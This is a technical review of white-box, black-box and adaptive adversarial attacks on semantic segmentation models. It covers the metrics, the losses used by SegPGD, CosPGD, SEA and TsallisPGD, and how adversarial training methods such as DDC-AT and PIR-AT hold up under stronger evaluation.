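# Adaptive and black-box attacks on image segmentation models

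## What segmentation models output and how attackers are classified

A semantic segmentation model assigns a class, such as road, person or sky, to every pixel of an image. Driverless cars use such models to find the edge of the road, and robots use them to tell floor from wall. As with other neural networks that work on images, changing each pixel by an amount too small to see can make large parts of the output wrong. Researchers call the change an adversarial perturbation and the altered image an adversarial example. They test a model's robustness by searching for such images.

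The usual robustness test uses either the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) or projected gradient descent (PGD). Both attacks come from work on image classifiers, which give one label to a whole image, and both require access to the model's internals. A model that withstands them may still be vulnerable to a better search for adversarial inputs, an attacker without that access, or one who has studied the model's defenses.

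### Scores, labels and how to grade them

The network's direct output is a large block of numbers. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, write it as $u = f(x)$: for an image $x$ of $w \times h$ pixels and a list of $K$ classes, the vector $u_{ij}$ holds $K$ scores (logits) for the pixel at position $(i,j)$. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, $p_r = e^{u_r}/\sum_k e^{u_k}$. The label map then keeps only the winner at each pixel:

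$$m_{ij} = \arg\max_{k=1,\dots,K} u_{ijk}$$

For a street scene of 2048 × 1024 pixels with 19 classes, a segmentation model computes about 40 million scores and reduces them to about 2.1 million labels, one per pixel. This reduction discards information that would help an attacker. A pixel at 51% road and a pixel at 99% road get the same label, so someone who sees only the label map cannot tell which is closer to changing class.

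The simplest grade for a label map is pixel accuracy, the share of pixels whose label matches the true map $y$:

$$\text{pixel accuracy} = \frac{1}{wh}\sum_{i,j}\mathbb{1}[m_{ij} = y_{ij}]$$

Its drawback is that big classes dominate it. Intersection over union (IoU) grades each class separately. For a class $s$, let $TP_s$ be the pixels that the model rightly labels $s$, $FP_s$ the pixels it wrongly labels $s$, and $FN_s$ the pixels of $s$ that it labels as something else. Then

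$$\text{IoU}_s = \frac{TP_s}{TP_s + FP_s + FN_s}, \qquad \text{mIoU} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{s=1}^{K}\text{IoU}_s$$

If an image has 90 road pixels and 10 pedestrian pixels, a model that labels everything road has a pixel accuracy of 90%. Its IoU is 90/100 = 0.9 for road and 0 for pedestrian, so its mIoU is 0.45. An attack that only relabeled the pedestrian pixels as road would therefore lower a perfect model's pixel accuracy by 10 points and its mIoU by 55.

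Real models show the same gap. In *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2016) trained several networks on one benchmark. Two of them, FCN-8s and SegNet, reached almost the same pixel accuracy (71.3% and 71.0%), but their mIoUs were 0.294 and 0.216, respectively. The networks all handled large, common things well and differed mostly on small, infrequent ones.

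The counts in the IoU formula normally cover the whole test set, so the model gets one IoU per class rather than one per image (other ways of averaging exist and give different results). An attacker who works on one image at a time therefore cannot tell from that image how much the attack changes mIoU. IoU is also still somewhat biased towards large objects. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* that a single car filling much of the frame outweighs many distant cars in the IoU for that class, and they add a second score that weights each pixel according to the size of its object.

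Evaluators must also choose which pixels to count. Benchmarks often leave out pixels that belong to no listed class. Croce and colleagues object to this in robustness tests, arguing that a real attacker will not limit the damage to the pixels the benchmark scores. They train their models with an explicit background class and attack every pixel.

### Three datasets

Most published results come from Pascal VOC, Cityscapes or ADE20K. Pascal VOC consists of photographs from the internet, labelled with 21 classes (20 kinds of object plus background). *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017), the first systematic study of the subject, used a reduced Pascal VOC validation set of 346 images.

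Cityscapes contains street scenes filmed from a car in 50 cities, most of them German. Annotators labelled 5,000 images in fine detail, spending more than an hour and a half on each. Cordts and colleagues divide these into 2,975 for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing. They withhold the test labels, so other researchers computing attack scores generally use the validation images. Evaluation covers 19 classes.

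ADE20K has 20,210 training images and 2,000 validation images of varied indoor and outdoor scenes. Its benchmark uses the 150 classes that cover the most pixels. Of these, 35 are "stuff" classes, such as wall, sky and road, which cover 61% of the dataset's pixels. The other 115 are discrete object classes, which cover 32%.

Two reference points help in interpreting scores on ADE20K. When Zhou and colleagues had their annotator redo 61 images after six months, the two versions agreed on 82.4% of pixels, so nobody should expect a model to get near 100%. Using the same fixed map for every image, with sky at the top, then wall and building, and floor at the bottom, gets about 20% of pixels right, so a model reduced to 20% pixel accuracy by an attack does no better than that map. On Cityscapes, the corresponding fixed map gets an mIoU of roughly 10%.

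Results on one dataset do not carry over neatly to another. When Arnab and colleagues attacked PSPNet with FGSM at a very large perturbation budget, the network kept 2.5% of its clean IoU on Cityscapes and 27.9% on Pascal VOC.

### The perturbation budget

Tests cap the size of the perturbation $\delta$, because an attacker with no limit could replace the whole image, which would not test the model. This cap is called the perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) describes the common ways to measure the size of a change: $\ell_0$ counts the pixels changed, $\ell_2$ is the Euclidean distance, and $\ell_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. Work on segmentation mostly uses $\ell_\infty$, which lets the attacker alter every pixel as long as no colour value changes by more than $\epsilon$.

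The attacker's task, for an untargeted attack (one that accepts any wrong label), is

$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_{a} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta)_a,\, y_a\big) \quad \text{subject to } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \text{ and } x+\delta \text{ a valid image}$$

where $a$ runs over the pixels and $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss, a number that grows as the prediction at a pixel gets worse. In a targeted attack the attacker picks the wrong labels in advance, for instance "road" where a pedestrian stands, and pushes the loss towards them.

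Papers write budgets on two scales. Colour values in an ordinary image file run from 0 to 255, and many programs rescale them to run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 8 in one paper is the same as 8/255 in another. Arnab and colleagues tried budgets from 0.25 to 32 on the first scale. At 8 a careful viewer can see the perturbation on a screen, and at 32 it is conspicuous. Even at 0.25, every model they tested lost at least 9% of its IoU. That result holds for an attacker who can feed unrounded numbers to the network. Saving the image as an ordinary file rounds its values to whole numbers, which would remove most of a perturbation that small.

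Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why such small changes matter. If the score is a weighted sum of $n$ input values, with weights of average magnitude $m$, an attacker can raise each input by $\epsilon$ where its weight is positive and lower it by $\epsilon$ where the weight is negative. Every change then increases the score, by $\epsilon m n$ in total. This total grows with the number of input values even if the cap $\epsilon$ on each change stays fixed, and a colour image of 1024 × 512 pixels has about 1.6 million input values. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same method to work on them.

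### FGSM and PGD

FGSM is that trick applied to a network. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which tells for each input value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. Then the attacker moves every value by the full budget in the harmful direction:

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x), y)\big)$$

For segmentation, $\mathcal{L}$ is the sum of the losses over all pixels. The method requires one gradient computation. It works poorly when the gradient changes direction within the budget, because it does not recompute the gradient after the first step.

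PGD takes smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x^{t}), y))\big)$$

The symbol $\Pi$ is the projection. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, it clips any value that differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$ to the nearest edge of the allowed range.

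A picture of two grey pixels shows the difference. Let their values be 100 and 120, let the budget be 4, and write $a$ and $b$ for the changes to the first and second pixel. Suppose the loss rises by

$$\Delta L = 3a - b + ab$$

The product term stands for the way a network combines pixels. The gradient is $(3+b,\ -1+a)$, which at the start is $(3, -1)$. FGSM reads the signs, plus and minus, and jumps to $(104, 116)$. There $a=4$ and $b=-4$, so the loss has changed by $12+4-16=0$. The attack has spent its whole budget and achieved nothing. PGD with steps of 2 does better:

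| Step | Gradient before the step | Image after the step | After projection | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, −1) | (102, 118) | (102, 118) | 4 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (104, 120) | (104, 120) | 12 |
| 3 | (3, 3) | (106, 122) | (104, 122) | 18 |
| 4 | (5, 3) | (106, 124) | (104, 124) | 24 |

After one step, the gradient for the second pixel has changed sign, so PGD reverses the direction in which it changes that pixel. The final value, 24, is the largest possible within the perturbation budget.

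PGD has no such guarantee on a real network, where the loss has many separate peaks, so the case for trusting it is empirical. For each of several images, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the image and found that the runs ended at different places with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their experiments used small images of handwritten digits and everyday objects, with one label each.

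### One perturbation, a hundred thousand decisions

An attack on a classifier has to change one prediction, but an attack meant to ruin a segmentation model's whole map has to change the predictions at 100,000 pixels or more with a single perturbation. A change that flips the prediction at one pixel may push the prediction at another further towards the correct label.

An attacker can need a larger budget to flip two labels together than to flip either one alone. Suppose, for the same two grey pixels, that the first label flips when $2a - b > 5$ and the second when $2b - a > 5$. With a budget of 4, the attacker can flip the first label by choosing $a=4, b=-4$, which gives $2a - b = 12$, or the second by swapping the two values. To flip both, the attacker must satisfy both conditions. Adding them gives $a+b>10$, but the budget allows at most 8. A budget of about 1.7 is enough to flip one label,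 while flipping both takes more than 5.

In practice the conflict is less severe than the worst case suggests, because neighbouring pixels depend on much the same parts of the image. Croce and colleagues show a targeted attack that completely changes an undefended model's map of an ADE20K scene to "grass" or "sky" with a budget of only 2/255. Damaging perturbations therefore exist, but they are hard to find. Standard PGD is poor at finding them because its usual loss puts most of the weight on pixels that are already misclassified.

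The main hazard in reading a robustness score is that a weak attack search can produce the same number as a robust model. The risk is greater for segmentation because the search has to change many pixel predictions at once and can fail in more ways. Unlike a classifier's answer, which is either right or wrong after an attack, a segmentation map may be 40% right, and someone has to decide whether that counts as a successful attack.

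### What the attacker can read

The standard names for kinds of attack come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its current taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), uses "evasion" for attacks that alter the input of a trained model and "poisoning" for attacks that corrupt the training. FGSM, PGD and all other attacks that perturb an image at test time are evasion attacks.

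Evasion attacks are classified first by the attacker's access to the model. An attacker who has the weights can compute gradients and run a white-box attack. Companies that sell predictions over the internet rarely release their weights, but they let customers submit images and see results. An attacker with only this access runs a black-box attack, and its difficulty depends on what the service returns.

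If the service returns confidence values, the attack is score-based. The attacker makes small changes to the image and can roughly estimate the gradient from how the scores change. If the service returns only the winning label at each pixel, the attack is label-only, also commonly called "hard-label" or, in NIST's terminology, "decision-based". Most small changes to the image then leave the labels unchanged. The Boundary Attack, an early method, deals with this by starting from an image that the model already gets wrong and moving along the boundary between right and wrong answers.

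In both cases, the attacker is limited mainly by the number of queries. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically evade classifiers with fewer than 1,000 queries, but there is little reason to expect the same figure for segmentation. *SegPAR* (2026), a label-only attack that alters only a small number of pixels, notes that the search space grows with the number of pixels and classes in the output. It adds that researchers have only recently begun to explore label-only attacks on segmentation.

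An attacker who cannot query the target model is left with a transfer attack. The attacker obtains or trains another model for the same task (the surrogate), computes a white-box attack on it, and hopes that the result also works on the target. This succeeds often enough to be a threat, because different networks learn partly similar decision boundaries.

NIST also has a "gray-box" category for attackers with partial information, such as the architecture without the weights. Serban and colleagues note that researchers studying adversarial examples seldom use this category and tend to treat such attacks as black-box. This is simpler, and an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights still cannot compute the target's gradients, though they can build a closer surrogate.

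### What the attacker knows about the defence

Many models have some protection, such as a filter that cleans the image first, a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, or a special training procedure. An attacker's knowledge of this protection is separate from their access to the model. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, distinguishes three levels of knowledge about a detector. A zero-knowledge attacker attacks the unprotected network, unaware that a detector exists. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detection scheme and how the detector was trained, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. A perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector's parameters and tries to evade the network and the detector at once.

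An attack designed without knowledge of the defence is an oblivious attack. An adaptive attack is one that somebody designs after the defence is fixed, with knowledge of how it works. Limited knowledge is enough for an attack to be adaptive in this sense, although it will usually be weaker than one with full knowledge. (The word does not refer to an attack that adjusts each query to the last reply. Most query attacks do that, including the ones whose designers never heard of the defence.)

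Arnab and colleagues ran an experiment that separates access from knowledge. They put a random image transformation in front of the segmentation network Deeplab v2. In one version, the system recompressed each image as a JPEG, with a quality setting drawn at random between 50% and 100%. They first computed an iterated form of FGSM on the bare network, using its gradients in full, and then passed the attacked images through the compression. The compression made the model look much more robust. When they reran the attack and accounted for the compression by averaging the gradient over random draws of the quality setting, nearly all of the gain disappeared. Blurring gave the same pattern, and two colour transformations offered no protection once the attack accounted for them.

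Both attacks were white-box, and the attacker had the same weights and gradients in each. The attacks differed only in whether they took the compression into account. An attacker with full knowledge knew the range from which the system draws its quality setting, but not the setting it would draw for a given image.

The same defence can face an attacker who has no access to gradients. Suppose a company offers the JPEG-protected model as an online service that returns only label maps, so customers cannot read the model's weights. One customer submits perturbed images and looks at the results without considering compression. Another has read in the company's documentation that it recompresses every upload. Since JPEG tends to remove faint, fine-grained patterns, the second customer can search only for coarser ones, or place a JPEG step in front of a surrogate model and attack the two together.

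| | Does not know about the JPEG step | Knows about the JPEG step |
|---|---|---|
| **Has the weights** | Computes gradients on the bare network (white-box, oblivious) | Averages gradients over the compression settings (white-box, adaptive) |
| **Sees label maps only** | Queries the service with arbitrary perturbations (black-box, oblivious) | Queries with patterns that survive compression, or attacks a surrogate with its own JPEG step (black-box, adaptive) |

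An oblivious attacker, who doesn't know about the defence, can do better against a defended model with a black-box attack than with a white-box one, despite having less access to the network. Black-box queries pass through the entire deployed system, including defences such as compression, so the outputs reflect the defence. An oblivious white-box attacker takes gradients from the undefended network, and these don't reflect the defence.

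Views on how much weight to give the left-hand column have become stricter. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) see no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence, and they reject the assumption that the defence is secret even when the attacker has only black-box access. They rely on Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. They add that the 2017 paper on detectors included a zero-knowledge attacker only to show that some defences failed even there. Its authors now regret not making this explicit and discourage others from citing the paper to support tests against such an attacker. A successful oblivious attack is still informative, because a better-informed attacker could do the same, but a failed one could mean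 either that the defence works or that the attacker aimed at the wrong system.

Published papers do not always separate access to the model from knowledge of the defence. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review, lists white-, gray- and black-box access to the model separately from none, limited or perfect knowledge of the detector. *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022) instead calls an attacker who is unaware of the defence "black-box" and a fully informed one "white-box". NIST's AI 100-2 also partly combines the two. It defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the machine-learning system, and Vassilev and colleagues treat adaptive attacks as white-box. By that definition, the first of the two attacks on Deeplab v2 would not qualify as white-box, although it used every weight in the network.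 A claim that a defended segmentation model "withstands white-box PGD" is therefore ambiguous until the reader checks whether the gradients passed through the defence.

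## Running a strong white-box attack first

When a segmentation model survives FGSM or PGD, the attack may simply have searched badly, and the most efficient way to check is to run a stronger attack with the same access. One gradient computation gives the attacker a direction for every colour value in the image, while a black-box attacker needs many queries to gather similar information. Running the strong white-box attack first also makes later tests easier to interpret. If a query attack breaks a model that PGD did not, the natural diagnosis is gradient masking, meaning that the defence makes gradients useless to the attacker without making the model's decisions more robust. That diagnosis is sound only if a strong white-box attack has already failed.

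The simplest improvement is to run PGD for longer. DDC-AT (Xu, Zhao and Jia, 2021) was the first serious attempt at adversarial training (training on attacked images) for segmentation, and its models looked robust. In *SegPGD*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) attacked the published Pascal VOC model with a budget of 8/255. PGD left an mIoU of 28.5% with 10 steps, 19.0% with 20, 14.3% with 40 and 10.5% with 100. An evaluator who stopped at 10 steps would have reported almost three times the mIoU found with 100, and the score was still falling.

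### Why cross-entropy misleads PGD

PGD needs so many steps partly because of the loss it maximises. The usual choice is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class at a pixel. Its derivative with respect to the score $u_k$ is $p_k - 1$ for the correct class and $p_k$ for any other. Croce and colleagues use this to bound the length of the gradient at one pixel, for $K$ classes:

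$$\frac{K}{K-1}(1-p_y)^2 \;\le\; \|\nabla_u \mathcal{L}_{CE}\|_2^2 \;\le\; (1-p_y) + (1-p_y)^2$$

Both bounds grow as $p_y$ falls towards zero, so the more wrong a pixel already is, the more it influences the next step of the attack.

Suppose that a model classifies 90% of an image's pixels correctly, with $p_y = 0.99$, and 10% wrongly, with $p_y = 0.01$. The loss's derivative with respect to the correct class's score has size $1-p_y$, which is 0.01 at each correct pixel and 0.99 at each wrong one. The correct pixels together contribute $0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.009$ and the wrong ones $0.1 \times 0.99 = 0.099$. The wrong pixels therefore have eleven times the influence of the correct ones, even though the attacker has nothing left to gain from pixels that are already wrong. The real ratio also depends on how strongly each pixel's scores respond to changes in the image. PGD uses only the sign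 of the gradient, so the overall size of the loss doesn't matter, but the balance between pixels determines which way each colour value moves.

When attacking a segmentation model, the loss can keep rising while the number of wrong pixels barely changes. Gu and colleagues plotted both during an attack on an adversarially trained network, and the misclassified pixels accounted for most of the loss. An attack on a classifier doesn't have this problem, because it is finished once the single label is wrong.

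### Shifting the weight to pixels that are still right

SegPGD, the attack that Gu and colleagues propose, multiplies the loss of correctly classified pixels by $1-\lambda$ and that of misclassified pixels by $\lambda$. The weight changes with the step $t$ out of $T$:

$$\lambda(t) = \frac{t-1}{2T}$$

In a 20-step attack, the first step ignores misclassified pixels. At step 11, a correctly classified pixel counts three times as much as a misclassified one, and by step 20 the two count almost equally. Gu and colleagues found that ignoring misclassified pixels throughout the attack worked less well, because pixels that the attack had flipped could become correct again once the loss no longer counted them.

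A three-to-one preference is small next to the 99-to-one imbalance in the example above. CosPGD, by Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, instead weights each pixel by how well its current scores agree with the correct label. In the notation of Croce and colleagues, with $\sigma$ the sigmoid function, which squeezes each score into the range from 0 to 1, the loss at a pixel is

$$\mathcal{L}_{CosPGD} = \frac{\sigma(u_y)}{\|\sigma(u)\|_2}\cdot \mathcal{L}_{CE}$$

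With two classes and scores of 4 for the correct class and −4 for the other, the weight is almost exactly 1. Swapping the scores reduces it to about 0.02. The weight shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the wrong class.

Croce and colleagues add two losses of their own. One of them, masked cross-entropy, sets the loss to zero at every misclassified pixel and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. It has the weakness that Gu and colleagues describe. Once a pixel is misclassified, it drops out of the loss, so a later step may flip it back and the attack can oscillate.

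The other loss is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities $p$ are from the true label, written as a distribution $e_y$ with all its weight on the correct class. With $m$ the average of the two distributions and $D_{KL}$ the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another,

$$\mathcal{L}_{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(e_y\,\|\,m)$$

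Differentiating with respect to the correct class's score gives a gradient of size

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, p_y\,(1-p_y)\,\ln\frac{1+p_y}{p_y}$$

The factor $p_y$ shrinks faster than the logarithm grows, so the gradient vanishes as $p_y$ goes to zero. The table gives the size of the derivative under each loss for a two-class model. Only comparisons within a column matter, since PGD discards the overall scale.

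| Probability of the correct class | Cross-entropy | Masked cross-entropy | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (confidently right) | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| 0.60 (barely right) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 0.30 (just flipped) | 0.70 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 (confidently wrong) | 0.99 | 0 | 0.02 |

The Jensen-Shannon loss gives the most weight to pixels near the border between correct and incorrect classification. These include pixels that have just flipped, which makes them less likely to flip back. The loss reduces the imbalance but doesn't remove it, since a confidently wrong pixel still outweighs a confidently correct one by between six and seven to one.

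Whether the Jensen-Shannon attack or the masked attack works better depends on the perturbation budget. On one adversarially trained model for Pascal VOC, the Jensen-Shannon attack left 88.7% pixel accuracy at 4/255 and the masked attack left 89.2%. At 12/255 the masked attack was clearly stronger, leaving 31.5% against 38.6%. Croce and colleagues conjecture that a large budget pushes flipped pixels so far past the decision boundary that they seldom return and can safely be ignored, while with a small budget most stay close to the boundary. The conjecture would also explain why masking did better in their tests than the warning from Gu and colleagues suggests, although the two groups also used different optimisers.

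### Attacking mIoU instead of pixel accuracy

These losses treat all pixels of equal confidence alike, so they mainly reduce pixel accuracy. An attack on mIoU has to give rare classes more weight, but a single image does not determine mIoU. Croce and colleagues get round this with an upper bound. Let $N_s$ be the number of pixels that truly belong to class $s$, so that the denominator of the IoU is $N_s + FP_s$. Leaving out the false positives can only make the fraction larger:

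$$\text{IoU}_s = \frac{TP_s}{N_s+FP_s} \le \frac{TP_s}{N_s}$$

Averaging over classes gives a bound on mIoU that is a sum over images, in which each correct pixel of class $s$ contributes $1/N_s$, where $N_s$ is the number of pixels in that class. The attack therefore divides the masked cross-entropy at each pixel by the size of that pixel's class. With 90 road pixels and 10 pedestrian pixels, flipping a pedestrian pixel lowers the bound nine times as much as flipping a road pixel. Croce and colleagues take the class sizes from the training images so that the attack uses no information from the test set.

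This balanced loss gave the lowest mIoU of five single attacks in 15 of 18 combinations of model and budget, but it is less effective at lowering pixel accuracy. On the same Pascal VOC model at 12/255, it reduced mIoU to 6.7% and accuracy to 36.9%, while the unbalanced version reduced them to 10.3% and 31.5%. An evaluator who reports both metrics therefore needs to run both attacks.

### Starting with too large a budget

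Croce and colleagues noticed that their attacks sometimes stalled at a given perturbation budget whatever the loss, although larger budgets eventually drove accuracy to zero. The gradients were therefore informative, but the search was failing to use them. Their solution is to start with a larger budget and reduce it in stages. Of 300 steps, the attack spends 90 at twice the target budget, 90 at one and a half times the target, and the last 120 at the target. Before each reduction, it projects the perturbation into the smaller range and continues from there. For a test at 8/255, the stages use 16/255, 12/255 and 8/255, so the final image is within the permitted range.

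Each stage uses APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size as it runs. With 300 steps in total, shrinking the perturbation budget from stage to stage worked better in almost every case than either a single run at a constant budget or three random restarts of 100 steps each, a common practice in image classification. The gains were largest at 12/255.

### SEA, and what it did to DDC-AT

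The Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) combines these pieces by attacking each image three times, once each with masked cross-entropy, balanced masked cross-entropy and the Jensen-Shannon loss. Each run uses 300 steps and a shrinking budget. For pixel accuracy, SEA keeps the worst result on each image. Choosing the worst combination for mIoU is harder, because mIoU depends on all the images together. The three runs require about 900 gradient computations per image, or 1.3 million for the 1,449 validation images of Pascal VOC. Croce and colleagues found that raising the limit to 500 steps lowered the scores by only about 0.1 points, and that repeating the test with other random seeds changed them by a few tenths of a point. SEA has no black-box component, so it can overestimate the robustness of a defence that masks gradients.

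The table shows the pixel accuracy of two Pascal VOC models under each of three attacks. PIR-AT is the training method that Croce and colleagues propose.

| Model | Clean | Budget | CosPGD | SegPGD | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDC-AT | 92.8% | 2/255 | 7.1% | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| DDC-AT | 92.8% | 8/255 | 4.5% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| PIR-AT | 92.7% | 8/255 | 77.8% | 74.2% | 71.7% |
| PIR-AT | 92.7% | 12/255 | 56.6% | 45.3% | 28.1% |

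About 74% of the pixels in the Pascal VOC validation set are background, so a model that labelled everything background would score far higher than DDC-AT does under any of these attacks. DDC-AT is somewhat robust at much smaller budgets. In *TsallisPGD*, Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026) attacked it with masked cross-entropy at 0.5/255, and its accuracy fell to 27.7%, against 4.2% for the same architecture without adversarial training. At 1/255 the figures were 2.4% and 0.1%. Adversarial training seems to have roughly doubled the budget at which the model's accuracy collapses, from less than one brightness level in an ordinary image file to about one.

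The gaps between the attacks in the table overstate how much the losses matter. Croce and colleagues ran CosPGD and SegPGD with ordinary PGD and a fixed step size, and used APGD and the shrinking budget only for their own losses. They also gave SEA three runs and the other attacks one each. Matyasko and colleagues gave every loss the same optimiser, the same 300 steps and the same shrinking budget. On the PIR-AT model at 12/255, CosPGD then left 34.6% instead of 56.6%, and SegPGD 35.9% instead of 45.3%. Masked cross-entropy stayed at 31.5%. Plain cross-entropy left 53.1% even with the better optimiser, so the loss also matters a great deal. But an evaluator who already has CosPGD code can get most of the improvement by changing the optimiser.

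### A model that holds up

A segmentation network normally contains a backbone, a feature extractor already trained to classify images. In PIR-AT, Croce and colleagues start from a backbone adversarially trained on ImageNet, a large classification dataset, and then train the whole segmentation network on images attacked with ordinary PGD at 4/255. They also tried training with their new losses and got no improvement over cross-entropy. This fits the theory, since a loss whose gradient vanishes on confidently wrong pixels does little to correct them.

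The starting backbone matters most when training is short. With two attack steps per image and 50 passes through the data, adversarial training gave 2.6% accuracy at 4/255 from an ordinary backbone and 86.7% from a robust one. Six times as many passes raised the ordinary backbone's accuracy to 86.5%. With five attack steps per image, the gap between the two backbones at 4/255 shrank to about two points.

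The PIR-AT model that scored 71.7% uses a newer architecture (UPerNet with a ConvNeXt backbone) than the DDC-AT model that scored 0.0%, so the two figures don't compare the training methods alone. When Croce and colleagues applied PIR-AT to PSPNet, the architecture that DDC-AT uses, the model kept 50.6% accuracy and an mIoU of 11.2% at 8/255. Architecture therefore accounts for some of the difference, but DDC-AT's accuracy is still about 50 points lower than PIR-AT's on PSPNet.

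The UPerNet model is doing more than labelling every pixel background, even though 71.7% is slightly less than the share of background pixels. It keeps an mIoU of 34.6%, while a model that labelled everything background would have about 3.5% over the 21 classes.

### Ten attacks, and the trouble with half-clean training

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) went further than SEA and attacked 22 adversarially trained models with ten white-box attacks at 8/255. Four of the attacks come from an earlier, four-loss version of SEA. Two are their own and use the Adam optimiser in place of PGD's sign steps; one maximises cross-entropy and the other reduces the cosine similarity between the scores and the true labels. The remaining four are DAG with two step sizes, ALMAProx and PDPGD. DAG targets only pixels that the model still classifies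 correctly, while ALMAProx and PDPGD look for the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify nearly every pixel. None of these four keeps to a fixed budget, so Halmosi and colleagues clip the resulting perturbations to 8/255.

They then keep the most damaging result from the ten attacks on each image. No single attack was best on every model, and combining them helped even against the more robust models. On one such model, a DeepLabv3 network for Cityscapes, the strongest single attack reduced accuracy to 50.5%, and the ten combined reduced it to 48.4%.

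The clearest pattern in the results concerns the training data. DDC-AT, and the adversarial training that Gu and colleagues built on SegPGD, both fill each training batch half with attacked images and half with clean ones. Halmosi and colleagues trained further models with attacked images only, keeping the other settings the same. These are the pixel accuracies for PSPNet, before and after the ten attacks:

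| Training | Attacked share of each batch | Pascal VOC | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDC-AT | half | 91.4% → 0.0% | 92.8% → 0.0% |
| PGD | half | 91.2% → 0.5% | 92.5% → 0.0% |
| SegPGD | half | 88.2% → 0.2% | 91.8% → 0.0% |
| PGD | all | 79.3% → 39.3% | 83.8% → 51.5% |
| SegPGD | all | 79.1% → 46.2% | 83.3% → 69.8% |

Every model trained on half clean and half attacked images lost essentially all its accuracy under the attack. The models trained only on attacked images kept a good deal of theirs, but they did worse on clean images. With PGD training, clean mIoU on Cityscapes fell from 61.9% to 32.7%. Background pixels also inflate the surviving accuracy on Pascal VOC. Without them, the model trained on PGD images alone got 40.6% right before the attack and 8.2% after it.

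This loss of clean accuracy seems avoidable. PIR-AT also trains only on attacked images, yet its clean accuracy is almost the same as an ordinary model's, helped by its newer architecture and robust backbone. Under the ten attacks, the smaller of two published PIR-AT models kept an mIoU of 32.8%, close to the figure from SEA, although many small objects disappeared from its segmentation maps. Halmosi and colleagues tested only two proportions of attacked training images, half and all, so their results don't show whether 80%, for example, would be enough.

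Ordinary PGD can rank the two kinds of training in the wrong order. Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, ran 120 steps of PGD on PSPNet models for Cityscapes. The half-clean PGD model kept an mIoU of 14.7% and the model trained only on attacked images kept 11.3%, so half-clean training looked slightly better. They then ran CIRA+, an attack that maximises cross-entropy while pushing the backbone's output in a random direction. The half-clean model fell to 0.7% and DDC-AT fell from 14.3% to 0.5%, while the model trained only on attacked images kept 13.8%. Halmosi and Jelasity hypothesise that half-clean training obscures the gradients that PGD follows. CIRA+ is also a white-box attack, and it exposed the weakness using the same weights and the same number of steps as PGD.

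### The state of testing since 2025

Most segmentation models in use have had no adversarial training. For *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a group at the University of Mannheim and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics tested 76 trained segmentation models across four datasets with PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, almost all the models failed completely, including recent transformer-based ones, and the group concluded that this budget is too severe to rank ordinary models. They used 20 steps per attack, arguing that this is enough to compare models. It is enough for a model that fails completely within 20 steps, but it would be a poor choice for adversarially trained models, since DDC-AT lost almost half its remaining mIoU between steps 20 and 100.

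The attacks themselves are still improving, but slowly. TsallisPGD, from May 2026, replaces cross-entropy with a family of losses controlled by a number $q$:

$$\mathcal{L}_q = \frac{1-p_y^{\,1-q}}{1-q}$$

The gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p_y^{\,1-q}$. When $q$ is below 1, this reduces the weight of pixels that are already misclassified, and a lower bound on the gradient's size peaks at $p_y = (1-q)/(2-q)$. The attack raises $q$ from −2 to 1 as it runs, so the peak moves from a probability of 0.75 towards zero, and the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy when $q$ reaches 1. Matyasko and colleagues compared the attack with five other single-loss attacks in 21 settings, and it was best or tied for best in 16 on accuracy and 13 on mIoU. The margins were often small. For example, on the PIR-AT model at 8/255, it left 72.8% and the next best attack left 73.0%.

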